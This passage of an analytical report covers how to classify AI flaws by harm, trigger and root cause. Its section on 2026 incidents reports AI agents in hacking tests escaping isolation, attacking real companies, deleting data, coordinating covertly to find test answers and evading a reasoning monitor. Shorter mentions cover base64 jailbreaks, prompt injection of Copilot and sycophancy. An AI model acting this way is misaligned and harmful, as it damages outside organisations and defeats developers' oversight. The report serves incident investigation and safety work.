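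One event can cause several harms. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud after using a system to detect it. Many lost their benefits and fell into debt. The accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families because the system treated a second nationality as a high risk. Hoffmann and Frase count both the financial loss and the unequal treatment as harms. A report field that allowed only one class of harm would omit one of them.

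Adding the ratings together would not work, because the levels only rank harms by severity. Two harms at level 2 are not necessarily as bad as one at level 4. But using only the highest rating can also mislead. In Gomez and colleagues' test, the Grok case reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine those ratings.

The simplest solution is to give each harm its own line, with the people affected, the kind of harm, the actual severity and the credible worst case. According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), the AIAAIC Repository already does part of this by rating severity for each combination of affected group and kind of harm, while the MIT tracker's ratings do not specify who was affected. In the Dutch case, separate lines for each group could show that immigrant families suffered both harms.

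## Root cause: why the flaw existed

A root cause is a condition in how people built, tested or deployed a system, without which a flaw would not have existed or persisted. For example, a shop's assistant might invent refund rules in long conversations because its software discards the refund policy. Rewriting that software should fix this flaw, but a root cause is that the shop tests only short conversations. If it keeps doing so, its next product could have another flaw that appears only in long ones. Knowing the root cause can therefore help a developer prevent flaws of other types too.

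Some researchers call a flaw's type its "root cause". *Not All Bugs Are the Same* (Catolino, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) sorts 1,280 bug reports from 119 open-source projects into nine "root causes", such as configuration bugs and bugs in the graphical interface. These classes can help a manager send each report to the right programmer, but they don't explain, for example, why someone configured a program wrongly.

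### Several conditions pass the test

To apply the definition, an analyst imagines the same history with one condition changed and asks whether the flaw would still have been there. In the refund example, at least four conditions pass:

| Condition | What would probably have happened otherwise | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training left the model inclined to fill gaps | The model would have admitted that it had no refund policy | The model's developer |
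| A programmer chose to drop the oldest text first | The software would have kept the policy | The shop's programmers |
| The tests covered only short conversations | Testers would have found the fault before release | The shop's testers |
| The shop deployed the assistant without a trial | A few customers would have revealed the fault in a trial | The shop's managers |

The first two helped create the flaw, and the others let it persist. The customer's long conversation is the trigger rather than a root cause, because the flaw would have been there without it.

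Conditions like these are often called contributing factors, since none was enough on its own. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on failures in high-technology systems, describes how investigators narrow them down. They use counterfactual reasoning to separate causal factors from context, then separate the root causes, which threaten future safety, from factors that belong only to the individual incident. By this standard, the shop should probably name its test design as the root cause, because it would let through any flaw that appears only in long conversations. The model's developer should name the training, because the same habit could affect every product that uses the model.

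Changing one condition at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose an employee had left the returns rule out of the policy text as well. Repairing only the software would not have helped, nor would completing only the text, so neither condition would count as a cause when tested alone. The analyst has to imagine changing both together.

### Where to stop asking why

Every cause has its own causes. The tests may have been short because the testers had only a week, and they may have had only a week because a manager had promised a launch date. An analyst who keeps going will eventually reach something like competition between shops, which nobody at the shop can change. A practical place to stop is a condition that somebody involved can change and that could lead to other flaws if it stays the same.

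Companies may stop looking for the root cause at a convenient point. *My favorite developer productivity research method that nobody uses*, a practitioner's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that incidents in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components. But a company that wants one person to be accountable for the follow-up work has an incentive to name one component as the root cause. In the refund case, the model's developer could blame the software that dropped the policy, and the shop could blame the model for inventing a rule.

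*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a more definite stopping rule for a single run by an AI agent. A model rereads the record of the run several times. For each possible mistake, it checks whether a later step fixed it and whether an unbroken causal path leads from it to the failure. It may change its answer only to an earlier mistake, and only if it can quote the record in support. This rule cannot identify causes that predate the run, such as a gap in testing or a hasty release.

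Correcting a step other than the earliest mistake can also work. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied agents that issue refunds and send emails for a simulated online retailer. They restored a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue. One agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five. With its original actions, the agent succeeded once in five attempts from step 43 and never from step 34. Both steps therefore seem to pass the counterfactual test, although five attempts are few.

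### Changing the suspected cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the transcript isn't enough to tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. In MAST, for example, failures to verify work also appeared frequently in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restart the agent from a saved point with only the suspected part of its history changed, which is rarely done. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a working state partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

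*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a similar test for context handling, in which investigators edit the text the model had at one decision point instead of rerunning the whole task. It classifies the problem as missing, degraded, buried or polluted information. The shop could put its policy back into the failed conversation and repeat the customer's question many times. If the share of invented rules fell from 20% to 2%, the result would support the missing policy as the cause. The shop should also try an irrelevant text of the same length, in case any change to the conversation has that effect.

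Such controls matter because an agent may succeed on a second attempt even without a correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore subtract the success rate without a correction from the success rate with one. By this measure, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

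A replay can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored five copies of each. At the higher of two failure rates, the copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

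If an exact replay is impossible, investigators can compare failure rates over many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for individual steps and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among steps that interact. A Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. The same arithmetic works for root causes. Suppose the assistant invents a rule in 20% of long conversations. Keeping the policy in place reduces this to 2%, teaching the model to admit ignorance reduces it to 4%, and doing both reduces it to 1%. Keeping the policy in place contributes 18 points if the shop does it first and 3 if it does it second, an average of 10.5. Teaching the model contributes 16 or 1, an average of 8.5. Recording only the larger cause would therefore omit nearly half of the 19-point reduction.

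### Opinions about causes

Few reports will get this much attention, so most answers to a root-cause question on a form will be guesses. This is why Chillarege and colleagues did not ask programmers where each defect was introduced.

Prevention, however, requires knowing the cause. The flaw's type alone would lead the shop to rewrite one procedure, but not to test long conversations. ODC's analysts could infer a weak development stage from defect types, but AI developers have no calibrated baseline for this, so they have more need to investigate causes directly. The objection still holds for routine forms, but it is much weaker when an investigator has logs, test plans and time to run experiments.

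The usual compromise, as in ODC, is to classify every report quickly and investigate causes only in the classes that stand out. The hypothetical developer whose customers reported 200 flaws, 68 of them in long conversations, would need about 13 hours to classify them all at four minutes each. If investigating one flaw takes two working days, investigating all 200 would take 400 days, but investigating ten of the long-conversation flaws would take only 20.

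The developer should also investigate a few flaws from other classes for comparison. Suppose that eight of the ten long-conversation flaws were in products whose testers had less than a week. If the same is true of eight in ten other flaws, the short testing time doesn't explain why long conversations stand out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered this problem in a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could label. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the collection's makers built it, rather than how dangerous such responses are.

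Rare classes need an exception. A flaw that could credibly kill somebody deserves an investigation even if only one person has reported it.

### Fault trees

Safety engineers often arrange causes in a fault tree, which starts with a failure and branches into the conditions that could produce it. A tree for the refund failure might look like this:

- The assistant states a false refund rule. This requires all three of the following:
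  - The customer asks about refunds.
  - The model invents a rule when it has none.
  - The model has no refund policy in its text. Either of these is enough:
    - The shop never supplied a policy.
    - The conversation exceeds the limit and the software drops the policy first.

Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of conditions that produce the failure. This tree has two, one for each way of losing the policy. Repairing the software prevents only one of these combinations, whereas a model that reliably flagged missing information would prevent both. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) notes that engineers normally use such trees to identify what can go wrong. It applies a formal theory of causation so that the trees can also explain why something has gone wrong.

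The tree leaves out the gap in testing because it explains the failure, not why the fault survived until release. Explaining that would require a second tree. The first tree also treats each branch as either true or false, but a language model may invent a rule in one conversation and not in the next.

Drawing fault trees by hand takes time. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius's four-week course project from 2024, used language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis. Mylius hoped to combine the causes of many past incidents this way, but warned that users must consider the method's shortcomings. The main one is probably that a model can suggest a plausible cause for almost any incident, even if the report contains no evidence for it. In Shentu's *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis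 with Generative AI* (2026), a human analyst builds the tree and the model only suggests further sub-causes. This seems safer, since the analyst can reject a branch before anyone counts it.

### Inferring causes from news reports

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is for people who have only public reports. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for the AI Incident Database and describe it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). It classifies incidents by the system's goal (such as translation), the methods and technologies the system uses (such as a transformer), and the technical causes of the failure (such as biased training data).

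Annotators can nearly always learn the AI system's goal from news reports. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what technology such systems tend to use. Finally, they infer the likely causes from those incidents and from technical knowledge. They mark each label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right. They attach the passages that support the label and can add a comment explaining their reasoning.

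This suits thin reports because readers can see which labels are inferences and check them against the text. In the first 41 incidents, experts assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes each, and 51% of all labels were only "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now shows these as the most common causes:

| "Known" causes | Incidents | "Potential" causes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
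| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Several of the "known" causes are properties an outsider can observe, such as a system's tendency to produce misinformation, but they don't explain why the system had those properties. The "potential" causes mostly concern data and training, which outsiders rarely see.

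Using earlier incidents as a guide could also reinforce mistakes. If the first annotators wrongly blame biased data for chatbot failures, later annotators may repeat those labels, and the counts would then make the cause look well established. Coverage is also limited. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the database's taxonomy fields are optional and that most reports have only the basic details.

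### Records that could establish a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* starts from the opposite end and asks what records an investigator would need. It borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a person's mistake to the organisation behind it. For AI agents it proposes three categories:

| Category | What it covers | In the refund example | Records that help to establish it |
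|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the code around the model | The code drops the policy first | System prompt, logs from that code, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | The conversation exceeds the limit | User's messages, outside text, details of tools and their errors |
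| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The model answers as if it knew the policy | The model's written reasoning, replies and actions |

The model's reasoning, replies and actions can help analysts identify factors in all three categories. In a scheme with separate fields, many contextual factors would be triggers, and system factors would be types or root causes. The categories can overlap, since a faulty reward can be a system factor because it is part of training, or a contextual factor because it defines the task. The paper advises analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

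The framework recommends that incident reports include the exact version of the system and any relevant, non-sensitive logs, and that developers keep fuller records for investigators. But those records may be deleted too soon. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. With a 30-day limit, the kettle conversation would be gone by the time the customer tried to return the kettle on day 50.

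### Whether a cognitive error is a cause

Saying that "the model misunderstood the request" may only restate the failure without explaining it. The paper partly acknowledges this by calling cognitive errors an "analytic category" of observable flaws in behaviour, which arise from the other two kinds of factor.

One of its examples shows the difficulty. Some models comply with a malicious request when a user writes it in base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits. The paper calls this a failure of understanding because the model does not recognise the request as malicious. But a model that gives a useful answer must have decoded the request, and the only evidence that it missed the malice is that it complied. The cause may also be that its safety training included few encoded requests. That would be a system factor, which the developer could test by adding more of them to the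 training.

Naming a cognitive error as the root cause explains more if there is evidence for the error besides the failure itself. The assumption of a 60-day rule might appear in a model's written reasoning before its answer, although that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached the answer. Experiments provide better evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which models often failed to correct a false statement in their own reasoning. When the researchers presented the same statement as coming from a user, a tool or a memory, the rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. "Failed to notice the error" would have been a poor label, because the models could often identify the error when it seemed to come from elsewhere.

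Cognitive errors are most useful as hypotheses. In the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the model may have mistaken hidden commands for the user's requests, or it may have recognised that they weren't and obeyed them anyway. Public accounts fit both explanations. An investigator with the logs could try to find out which is right. Until someone does, the cognitive error belongs in the description of the behaviour, not in the root cause field.

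### Who, why and when

The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository is much easier to fill in. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) to organise risks described in other publications. Its three fields record whether a human or an AI caused the risk (entity), whether the outcome was expected (intent), and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment (timing). Each field also allows "other". The current version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and the researchers could classify 86% of the risks.

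*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model applied the taxonomy to the full AI Incident Database, with a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for each incident. This appears to be an exception to Sidhu and colleagues' finding that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the whole database. Mylius advises treating the trends as illustrative until further checks are done.

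These answers give little guidance on how to fix a flaw. The invented refund rule, the false claim of drug use and ChatGPT's goblins would probably all be classified as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", but they need different remedies. Timing records when the risk occurs rather than when somebody could have prevented it. The entity is also debatable, since a human chose to drop the oldest text first. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, which their scheme simplifies. Partly for this reason, they put 21% of the classified risks under "other". The taxonomy is still useful for separating deliberate misuse from accidents, which often call for different policies.

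### Why "unknown" must be an answer

Outsiders usually cannot see the training, testing and release decisions where most root causes lie, and even the developer may not know the cause. OpenAI was unsure why its April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering, and suggested that several changes might have caused it in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

If a form requires a root cause, people who don't know it have to guess, and their guesses are recorded as data. Suppose investigators establish the causes of 20 flaws and find that 10 came from training data and 10 from gaps in testing. The people who reported another 80 flaws don't know the cause, but they all choose training data because they have heard that it causes most problems. A chart of all 100 flaws would then show training data as the cause of 90%. If the form had allowed "unknown", the chart would show 10 flaws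 from each known cause and 80 with an unknown cause. For the same reason, reporters should be able to leave the cause open in a first report until an investigation is complete, as the European Commission's reporting template allows.

A confidence mark lets people record a reasonable guess about a cause instead of entering "unknown" or presenting the guess as a finding. GMF's two marks show how sure the annotator is, but not why. It would be more informative to mark a cause as "suspected" if somebody inferred it from similar cases, "documented" if logs or plans support it, and "tested" if changing the condition changed the result. Analysts could then count the three groups separately and check whether a pattern holds without the suspected causes.

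The shop could start with "unknown" when the customer's screenshot arrives, and change it to "documented" when somebody reads the test plan and finds no long conversations. It could reach "tested" by running long conversations on the version it originally released. If the invented rule appears, better tests would probably have caught the flaw. Otherwise, the shop should look for another reason why the flaw reached customers.

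## The four fields applied to AI agents that acted on real systems in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts of AI agents that had acted on other organisations' real systems, mostly while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Both companies had detailed logs and ran experiments afterwards. Few companies would investigate an invented refund rule this thoroughly. The detail makes it possible to try all four fields on real cases and see which answers are still missing.

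### What the agents did

Four of the cases come from Anthropic's "capture-the-flag" tests, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. The same outside partner built all four tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of the cases. In September, Anthropic added the fourth and reassessed the others.

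- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records.
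- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The visa case was milder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, but does not name the organisations involved.

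OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In July, agents taking a very difficult hacking test escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They went looking for the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had set up a message board where they shared discoveries and divided the work.

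### The cases in four fields

The table treats the agent's behaviour as the sign of a flaw in the model, so the type field describes that flaw. Root cause has two columns because an investigator has to explain both why the agent could reach real systems and why it acted against them.

| Case | Type | Trigger | Impact | Root cause: test set-up | Root cause: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Explains away signs that targets are real | Test had an open internet connection | Malicious code on 15 systems; access to a security company's database | Misunderstanding with the partner; incomplete checks | Unknown |
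| Opus 4.7 | Assumes that a real company is part of the exercise | Open connection; simulated target hard to reach | Loss of a company's data and credentials | Same | Unknown |
| Research model | Misreads signs that targets are real | Open connection; simulated target out of reach | Access to a company's application | Same | Unknown |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Disregards possible harm to outsiders | Open connection; simulated target out of reach | Access to outside systems | Presumably the same | Unknown |
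| Visa applications | Unknown | Practice environments failed to load | 20 false applications, none processed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Cheats, persists with seemingly impossible tasks and adopts other agents' goals | Agents broke through the test's isolation; many tasks had no known solution | Loss of private data and credentials | Undiscovered software vulnerability; no monitoring of written reasoning; missed warnings | Suspected: training reinforced cheating |

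The evidence for the type is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said this in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, so "explains away" does more than restate the failure.

The Opus 4.7 case needs a different label because the model recognised that the company was real. It assumed the company was a permitted target because the company was reachable and the name matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The type in the visa case has to remain unknown, because "submitted a real form" would describe only the behaviour.

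Most of the model causes are unknown. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no definitive source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. OpenAI found a possible cause in a training run that contributed to its research model. Complex cheating became more common during that run, and the training then reinforced it. The table marks this cause as suspected because OpenAI says only that it may have contributed.

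### Impact groups the cases better than expected

If harm were a poor guide to shared flaws, these cases should fall into different impact classes. They do so only if the classes are narrow enough to separate deleted records, stolen credentials and false visa applications. Five of the six cases involve unauthorised access to somebody's systems, so a broad class such as "security breach" would group those five together.

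Severity is a less reliable guide. In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its impact, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The harm could have been much worse if ordinary businesses had installed it, so the credible worst case should be well above the actual severity.

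People also disagree about how serious the government cases were. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. In a statement that Curi and colleagues published, a White House task force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic was describing the consequences, while the task force seems to have been judging the conduct.

### The shared trigger, and why it is partly an artefact

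In all six cases, the broad trigger was that an agent could reach real systems when its developer meant it to work in an isolated or practice environment. The connection was already open in Anthropic's four hacking tests, whereas OpenAI's agents forced their way out. The label for the visa case is less certain because it depends on a single news report, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, in which Cross (2026) reports that the agents submitted the applications after practice environments failed to load.

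After OpenAI disclosed its own case on 21 July, Anthropic used this trigger to find other incidents. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 test runs for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and it found three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed anything, so Anthropic would not have learned of either case by waiting for complaints.

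Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the breach before anyone connected it to OpenAI, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face could describe the impact, but it presumably could not tell that the intruder was taking a test, so only OpenAI could report the trigger.

However, Anthropic's search also explains much of the pattern, since its four incidents share a trigger partly because Anthropic was looking for that trigger. They also come from one partner's tests, so they may be a single set-up fault counted four times. In that case, the table contains only three independent examples.

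A few selected cases can illustrate a method, but they cannot show how often anything happens, even when they come from a large set of transcripts. The three incidents that Anthropic first found involved six runs, or about 0.004% of those it searched, but that total includes every run in which a model might have had internet access, not only those in which it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. That figure applies only to one model in one set of tests.

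A second, less obvious trigger in most of the cases was that the agent couldn't complete its task in the intended way. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and the research model could not reach its target at all. The early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the task once it realised that its target was unreachable, according to SecurityWeek. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Mythos 5 is a less certain example, because Anthropic does not know whether the test's designers intended the route it took.

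An impossible task may be a more useful trigger for testers than the open connection, because they can recreate it inside a sealed environment without endangering anyone. Both companies have started to address this trigger. Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

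### Whether the set-up or the model was to blame

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Its preferred explanation had changed in six weeks, although the trigger was the same.

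Some news coverage still emphasised the set-up. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, discussed the models' flawed reasoning but traced all four incidents to one root cause, the misconfiguration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also placed the cause in the environment. Someone classifying the incidents from these articles alone might record a single root cause, although Anthropic had already published evidence against the models.

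Both the set-up and the model are needed to explain the incidents. Anthropic believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the set-up passes the counterfactual test. The choice of model also made a large difference, at least in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The UK tests also support the conclusion that the model mattered, because the testers had opened the connection on purpose and Mythos 5 still went beyond its task.

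The wording of the prompts may have contributed too. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were off limits, and in July the company thought that a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments only partly support this. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A rule that appears once, at the start of a run lasting 10 hours or more, might lose its effect in the same way. But it might also keep the model from starting an attack at all, which the replays could not show.

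OpenAI's set-up also failed in more than one way. The agents used a vulnerability that nobody had known about, but an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, when it observed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the company resumed the hacking tests after repairs. Repairing the vulnerable software would not correct that failure of communication.

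The type also matters, because a remedy for one model's flaw may not work for another's. OpenAI found that its current software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some of those agents had written openly that they were attacking an outside company. Anthropic tested a comparable monitor on its own incidents, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated descriptions of its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. An analyst who grouped the cases only by trigger might recommend that both companies monitor written reasoning, and overlook this weakness.

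### A reasonable labelling that hides the pattern

Another analyst might treat the test environment as the faulty system and choose from the eight candidate triggers for AI. The labels could then look like this:

| Case | Type | Trigger | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | Misconfigured network | Ordinary request | Misunderstanding with a partner |
| Visa applications | Unknown | Tool or environment failure | Unknown |
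| Hugging Face | Vulnerable software in the test environment | Interaction with other agents | Insufficient security testing |

These choices are all defensible. Anthropic had asked its models to hack something, which is an ordinary request in a hacking test. The practice environments for the visa task reportedly failed, and OpenAI's agents relied heavily on one another's messages. But the three rows no longer share a known class, so an analyst who read the Hugging Face report would have no reason to search other companies' tests for open connections. The labels would also point analysts to networks and software, and perhaps nobody would examine the models.

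The labels change so much because each incident contains at least two flaws, one in the test environment and one in the model. The open connection belongs in the type field for the environment's flaw and in the trigger field for the model's flaw. An analyst who has only one set of fields must choose which flaw to describe. It would be better to write a separate record for each flaw and link the records to the same incident. Anthropic's partner could then correct the network while Anthropic worked on the model, and fixing one flaw would not close the record for the other.

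The list of triggers also needs a class for agents that can reach real systems during a test, and another for tasks that an agent cannot complete as intended. The first should be broad, because "misconfigured test" would exclude both the UK tests, where the access was deliberate, and OpenAI's, where the agents created the access themselves. Since both classes are based on six cases, they will naturally fit those six. Only later incidents can show whether they help developers find flaws they would otherwise miss.

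## Whether different people assign the same classes

Both sets of labels for the 2026 agent incidents were reasonable, but only one revealed a shared trigger. If analysts often differ this much, a chart of triggers may depend more on who classified the reports than on what went wrong. Researchers test for this by having several people classify the same reports separately and measuring how often they agree.

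### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of reports that two people put in the same class. But some matches happen by luck. Two people who tossed coins to choose between two classes would match about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To estimate chance agreement between two people, an analyst multiplies the share of reports that one person put in each class by the share that the other put in the same class, then adds up the results.

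Suppose two people sort 100 reports into "privacy" and "other", and agree on 80. If each puts half the reports in each class, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Now suppose each puts 90 of the reports under "other":

| | Second person: other | Second person: privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First person: other | 80 | 10 |
| First person: privacy | 10 | 0 |

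Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The low value is appropriate because each person found ten privacy reports and none were the same.

Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when most reports fall in one class. *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues, 2012) therefore also gives an adjusted measure, twice the observed agreement minus 1. This measure equals 0.6 in both examples, so it would hide the complete disagreement about privacy. Publishing the whole table is safer for rare classes.

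### Studies of software defects

*The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) used records from a small software project in Germany. Two inspectors read each piece of code separately and, before they met, classified the defects they had found into 11 types adapted from ODC. The inspectors logged 605 defects, but the researchers could compare labels only where both inspectors had found the same defect. This left 99 of 432 defects for one pair of inspectors and 41 of 173 for the other.

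Kappa was 0.66 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second. El Emam and Wieczorek call values above 0.6 good and those above 0.75 excellent. The developers said they sometimes had trouble telling "assignment" defects from those in the "data" class, which the project had added. When the researchers merged the two classes, the first kappa rose to 0.73 and the second did not change. Merging classes is worthwhile if both would lead to the same action, but otherwise it discards useful information.

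Defects that both inspectors notice may also be easier to classify than those only one notices. To check this, the researchers simulated how each inspector would have classified the defects they missed, based on that inspector's other choices. Kappa almost never fell below 0.6, which is reassuring, but the simulation assumed that the missed defects were no more confusing than the rest. Also, nearly half of the defects in the larger set concerned documentation, such as missing comments, which are probably easy to recognise.

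People with less experience agreed less. Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, gave 112 second-year students six hours of training and then asked them to choose the ODC type of 24 defects. Each defect was in a short piece of code with comments that showed the correction. On average, 69% of students chose the most popular type for a defect. The average was 54% for defects unlike any training example and 89% for defects that resembled at least two.

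Training therefore seems to help a great deal, although some of the students may simply have recognised a familiar case. The students seldom noticed when they were unsure, and gave a single, less popular answer about ten times as often as they left the answer blank or chose two classes. They confused "algorithm" with both "assignment" and "checking", as did participants in an earlier study (Henningsson and Wohlin, 2004). In that study, eight people with at least a master's degree but little experience of classification sorted 30 defects, and the results suggested that their choices were subjective.

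Agreement was much lower for ODC's impact field. In *Two datasets of defect reports labeled by a crowd of annotators* (2018), Hernández-González, Rodriguez and colleagues used five annotators of unknown reliability because they had no expert on the products. Derek Jones measured the annotators' agreement in Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 defects in the Compendium project and 0.28 to 0.33 for 675 defects in Mozilla. Jones was not surprised, because assigning classes such as "installability" requires knowledge of the product, and the annotators presumably had only the text of each report.

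Vetro' and colleagues also studied impact, but used a different list. Three students and three experienced engineers classified 78 defects in a web application by the quality each defect reduced, such as reliability or usability. They could choose several qualities per defect, so the researchers gave partial credit when answers overlapped. Kappa for pairs of people ranged from 0.21 to 0.61 with six broad classes, and from 0.13 to 0.49 with 22 narrower ones.

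### Why the results differ

These studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much each difference matters. Knowledge of the software is probably important. One inspector in each of El Emam and Wieczorek's pairs had written the code, whereas the people who labelled the Mozilla defects were probably outsiders. The studies also differ in which fields people labelled. People can look at the correction that determines a defect's type, but its impact depends on what happens to a customer.

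The number of classes also affects agreement. In Vetro' and colleagues' study, the same people agreed less about the same defects when they had to choose from 22 classes. In a simpler task described by Jones, two people sorted 215 changes to the Linux operating system into four classes, such as correcting a fault or adapting to a new environment. They agreed on 192, with a kappa of 0.805.

Better instructions can't replace missing facts. When Vetro' and colleagues added more detailed guidelines, agreement fell slightly. All six participants said the guidelines were not very useful overall and that they would pay a small amount for more information, such as fuller defect reports. No definition of "long context" would help somebody who has only the kettle customer's screenshot.

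Members of the public who report AI flaws are in much the same position as the annotators who disagreed most. A public form should therefore offer only a few broad classes, with examples of each, and leave the narrower ones to someone who can see the logs.

### Studies of AI incidents

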